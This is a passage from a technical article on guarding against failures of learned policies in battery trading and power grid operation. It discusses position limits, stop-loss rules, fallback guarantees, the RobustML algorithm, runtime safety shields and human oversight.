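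A position limit caps how much a policy may buy, sell or hold. For a battery, it can also be a minimum reserve. Suppose the owner of one of the South Australian batteries that sold too early in June 2026 had kept 0.2 MWh back until the evening peak was over. That energy would have earned A$80 if sold early at A$400 per MWh, and A$4,060 if sold at the maximum price of A$20,300 per MWh. Holding the reserve would pay if such a spike came more often than about one evening in fifty, even if the reserve earned nothing on the other evenings. A policy trained on records without spikes would not learn to hold a reserve for them, so the limit adds information missing from the data.

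A stop-loss rule halts trading after a set loss. Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, define one with three settings. The investor leaves a strategy when its total return over the last J periods falls below −γ, and comes back when its return in a single period reaches δ. The effect on the average return is

(share of time stopped) × (safe return − strategy's expected return while stopped)

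If returns follow a random walk, past losses don't help predict future ones. The strategy's expected return is then the same during a stop as at any other time, so if it exceeds the safe return, stopping always lowers the average return. Stopping can raise the average return when losses tend to persist. In a test on American stock and bond futures from 1993 to 2011, one version of the rule raised the return by 1.5 percentage points and cut volatility by 5 percentage points.

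An outdated policy is an extreme case of persistent losses, but its owner also needs a good rule for restarting it. Suppose the battery's owner decides when to restart based on what the idle policy would have earned. With the daily standard deviation of €40 assumed earlier, the policy would still have made a profit of €24 or more on about one day in twelve at the new prices. An owner who restarted after one such day would be running the losing policy again within about two weeks on average.

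### A fallback with a guarantee

An owner can also compare the learned policy with a simple rule and switch to the rule if the policy falls too far behind:

1. Follow the learned policy, and keep a running total L of its costs.
2. Calculate S, the total cost the simple rule would have had over the same time.
3. When L first exceeds S + b, switch to the simple rule for good.

The margin b is the shortfall the owner will tolerate. One step before the switch, L was still at most S + b. If the policy can cost at most m more than the rule in a single step, L is at most S + b + m at the switch. From then on the system follows the rule, but it may start from a different state, such as an emptier battery. If that difference adds at most c to later costs, the final cost is at most

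(simple rule's total cost) + b + m + c

If the switch never happens, the final cost is at most the rule's cost plus b. The argument holds regardless of how the learned policy works or what data it was trained on.

Suppose the simple rule is to leave the battery idle and b is €200. Losses count as costs here, so a profit is a negative cost. If the new prices apply from the first day, the policy loses €32 a day and the switch happens after seven days, when the loss has reached €224. This overshoots b by €24. Switching adds no cost because the battery ends every day empty.

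The same guarantee allows a large drawdown if the policy has previously done well. After 100 days at the old prices, the policy is €2,400 ahead of idling. The switch comes only after it has lost that lead and another €200, which takes 82 days. Accumulated profit falls from €2,400 to −€224, a drawdown of 109%. Restarting the comparison every 30 days would bring the switch after 14 bad days and a loss of €448. But each new period allows another shortfall of €200, so the limit for twelve periods rises to €2,432.

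The guarantee also requires the owner to know three quantities. One is S, the cost of actions nobody took, which is hard to calculate for a large plant whose bids move prices. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) address this problem in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* for systems such as data-centre cooling, where an agent never observes the temperatures that the trusted controller would have produced. They limit how far the agent's actions may stray from that controller's, so that total cost stays close to the controller's at every step. To set this limit, the designer must know how strongly costs and future states can react to a change in action, and how long the trusted controller takes to absorb a disturbance.

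The second quantity is m. One MWh bought at the Australian maximum price costs A$20,300, far more than most owners would choose for b. A ban on charging when the price is above, say, A$300 per MWh would make m small enough for the guarantee to be useful.

The third is c, the cost of switching. If the learned policy sells the battery's energy before the price spikes, a fallback rule that would have waited has nothing left to sell, and c could be A$20,300 for each missing MWh. Umenberger and Rasmussen (2026) point out in *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* that two policies with different charge levels at midnight have different options the next day, which makes the policies harder to compare. Their simplest solution is to make every policy end the day near a set level, such as 50%, as many operators already do.

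Finally, the limit is relative to the simple rule, which can itself perform badly. In the PJM back-test, an owner who fell back on the rolling optimiser would have been using the method with the deepest drawdown, 61.63%.

### Algorithms that use learned advice

A permanent switch gives up the learned policy's benefits if the policy recovers after a bad spell. Learning-augmented algorithms are designed to use a learned policy's advice without depending on it. *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (2026), which deals with buying energy, gives the two usual measures for them. An algorithm is (1 + ε)-consistent if it never costs more than 1 + ε times what following the advice would have cost. For example, if ε = 0.1 and following the advice would have cost €100, the algorithm costs at most €110. An algorithm is γ-robust if it never costs more than γ times the lowest cost possible in hindsight, however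 bad the advice.

Early guarantees were loose. The algorithm in *Chasing Convex Bodies and Functions with Black-Box Advice* (2022) switches between the advice and a conventional method but may cost nine times as much as the advice alone. In *Robust machine-learned algorithms for efficient grid operation*, Christianson, Yeh and colleagues (2025) brought this factor close to 1 with RobustML, which can switch back and forth.

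RobustML starts with the learned policy. It switches to the simple method when two conditions hold: the learned policy has incurred a cost of at least 2D/ε since the last such switch, and the simple method's total cost is less than δ times the learned policy's. It switches back when the second condition fails. Here D is the largest possible cost of moving from one policy's settings to the other's.

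A round trip between the two adds at most 2D. Because the learned policy must first cost 2D/ε, all the round trips together add at most ε times its total cost. The time spent on the simple method adds at most δ times that total. RobustML therefore costs at most 1 + ε + δ times as much as the learned policy. Christianson and colleagues also prove a limit relative to the simple method:

(1 + (1 + ε)/δ) × (simple method's cost) + (1 + 2/ε) × D

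| ε and δ | Limit relative to learned policy | Limit relative to simple method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 times its cost | 12 times its cost + 21D |
| 0.4 | 1.8 times | 4.5 times + 6D |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 3.4 times + 3.9D |
| 1.0 | 3 times | 3 times + 3D |

With δ = 0.1, RobustML stops using the learned policy only if the simple method would have cost less than a tenth as much. In power plant operation, where the costs of different methods often differ by 10% or 15%, that may never happen.

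Christianson and colleagues tested RobustML on a modified version of SustainGym's gas plant. The learned policy imitated an MPC controller that plans six steps ahead, and the simple method minimised only the current step's cost. With accurate forecasts, the learned policy cost 10% to 15% less than the simple method, but it became more expensive as the researchers added random errors to the forecasts. With ε and δ at 0.7 or 1.0, RobustML did about as well as the learned policy when forecasts were good, and close to or better than the simple method when they were bad. At 0.1, it kept using the learned policy too long.

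In a further test with added wind power, the learned policy's advantage grew up to about 200 MW of wind and shrank as wind approached 400 MW. With both settings at 1.0, RobustML was cheaper than either method at every level of wind, because the two methods did better at different times. This is encouraging evidence for a higher renewable share, though the plant's reward doesn't include electricity prices. RobustML also doesn't enforce strict limits on how fast a generator can change its output.

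Such guarantees carry over poorly to trading. If a plant costs €100,000 a day under the simple method, a limit of three times that cost would allow €300,000, before adding the term for D. Ratios also make little sense when profits can be negative. Umenberger and Rasmussen's battery algorithm, which takes advice on what cost to assign to wear, assumes that a day's revenue is never below zero and has a known maximum, but Australia's battery fleet lost money on three days in May 2026. According to *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), in some problems every algorithm with the best possible combination of consistency and robustness is brittle, meaning that a small error in the advice can wipe out the benefit of using it.

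### Runtime shields on power grids

For a power grid, the main danger is an overloaded line, and a financial comparison may come too late to prevent one. A runtime shield simulates each proposed action before it takes effect and rejects any that would be unsafe. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a shield that simulates only one step ahead. The table shows averages from 20 runs on a small simulated grid after the forced loss of a line. A loading above 100% is an overload.

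| Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Highest line loading | Actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 50 | 121% | None |
| Learned policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled survival time but did not keep the lines within their limits. It looks only one step ahead, so it cannot detect an overload that builds up slowly, and rejecting an action does not help if the grid is already overloaded. The two-level policy, which selects from a short list of pre-approved actions, needed the shield only once in every four runs. Its better result is probably due more to the policy than to the shield, but Malik did not report this test for the two-level policy without the shield.

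Malik then ran the controllers on a much larger grid without retraining them. All of them completed all 200 steps, including the unshielded policy, whose highest loading was 88%, compared with 87% for the full system. That test was too easy to show whether a shield helps on an unfamiliar grid, and neither test raised the renewable share.

A shield has an advantage after a structural change because the physics of power flow stays the same when more wind farms connect, but its model must include those wind farms. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, warn that methods guaranteed in theory to stay within limits may break them in practice, because simulations differ from real grids. They found few real-world uses of these methods, mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management.

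### Simple rules can become outdated too

Falling back on a simple rule helps only if the rule still works after the change that makes the policy fail. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares learned policies with a simple rule in a simulation where a controller could change the number of copies of an online service every 15 seconds, between one and ten. More copies cost more, but too few made the service slow, which counted as a violation. The rule adjusted the number to keep processors about 70% busy. The learned policies trained on traffic that drifted at random, then ran on five other traffic patterns without retraining. The table shows the results for PPO.

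| Traffic | PPO violations | Rule violations | Extra cost of PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 41% |
| Regular cycle | 0 | 0 | 36% |
| Steady increase | 0 | 0 | 18% |
| Random drift (training) | 12.6 | 10.8 | 13% |
| Bursts | 13.7 | 30.0 | 24% |
| One sudden spike | 19.1 | 15.0 | 43% |

PPO held up on steady traffic and failed on bursts. Zhang and colleagues argue that a change in traffic cannot hurt the simple rule, because it was never trained on any traffic. The rule was the cheapest acceptable controller throughout, but on bursts it had more than twice as many violations as PPO, because it reacts only once processors are busy. PPO also did almost as badly on its training traffic, so unfamiliar conditions explain little of its failure on bursts. The violation counts need some caution, since the study reports up to 989 for another algorithm in tests of only 240 steps.

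In South Australia, solar power made a simple rule obsolete. When a large power source fails and the grid's frequency drops, an automatic system disconnects groups of customers to restore the balance. This works only if the disconnected areas are consuming power. Ho and Riesz explain in *Distributed PV Integration* that an area with enough rooftop solar can supply power to the grid instead. Disconnecting it then makes the frequency fall faster.

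The rule probably needs 800 to 1,200 MW of demand to disconnect. At 1.36pm on 7 November 2020, only 12 MW was available, and about half of the groups on the local networks were exporting power. Some older solar systems would also have shut down as the frequency fell, removing up to another 180 MW of generation. The rule used no training data, but like an outdated policy, it failed because the power system had changed.

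It was easier to repair, however, because engineers could identify the assumption that no longer held. A neural network with the same flaw would not have contained an explicit rule that the area consumes power. According to AEMO's *Adapting and managing Under Frequency Load Shedding at times of low demand*, the market operator studied the problem in July 2020 and tightened limits on imports from Victoria that October. In 2021 it worked with the local network company to introduce switches that stay closed when an area is exporting. The repair is still incomplete. In a June 2026 letter, AEMO (2026) says it still restricts flows on the link to Victoria and expects to lift most of these limits once a second link is complete.

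### When people can step in

Whether a person can act as the fallback depends first on how much time there is. Disconnecting customers after a fault takes milliseconds, so people can only set the rule in advance. A market with five-minute prices requires 288 decisions a day. A trader can't check each one carefully but can change a price limit or switch the policy off. A day-ahead bid leaves hours for review. People also have time to respond to problems that develop slowly. Since 2021, for example, AEMO has several times directed South Australia's transmission company to keep demand above a minimum level when the state was cut off from the other states or at risk of it.

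Grid control rooms can combine a policy, a simulator and a person. *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support* (Donnot, Guyon and colleagues, 2017) describes a design, developed with the French grid operator RTE, in which a simulator tests every action before the system proposes it to the staff or carries it out. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023), an RL agent likewise makes suggestions while operators keep control. A person adds most when they have information the simulator lacks, such as a planned repair.

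For a battery, it is practical to have an automatic rule stop the policy after an alarm and a person decide whether to restart it. That person can check for new market rules, a power station under repair or many new batteries. The policy's inputs may include none of these.
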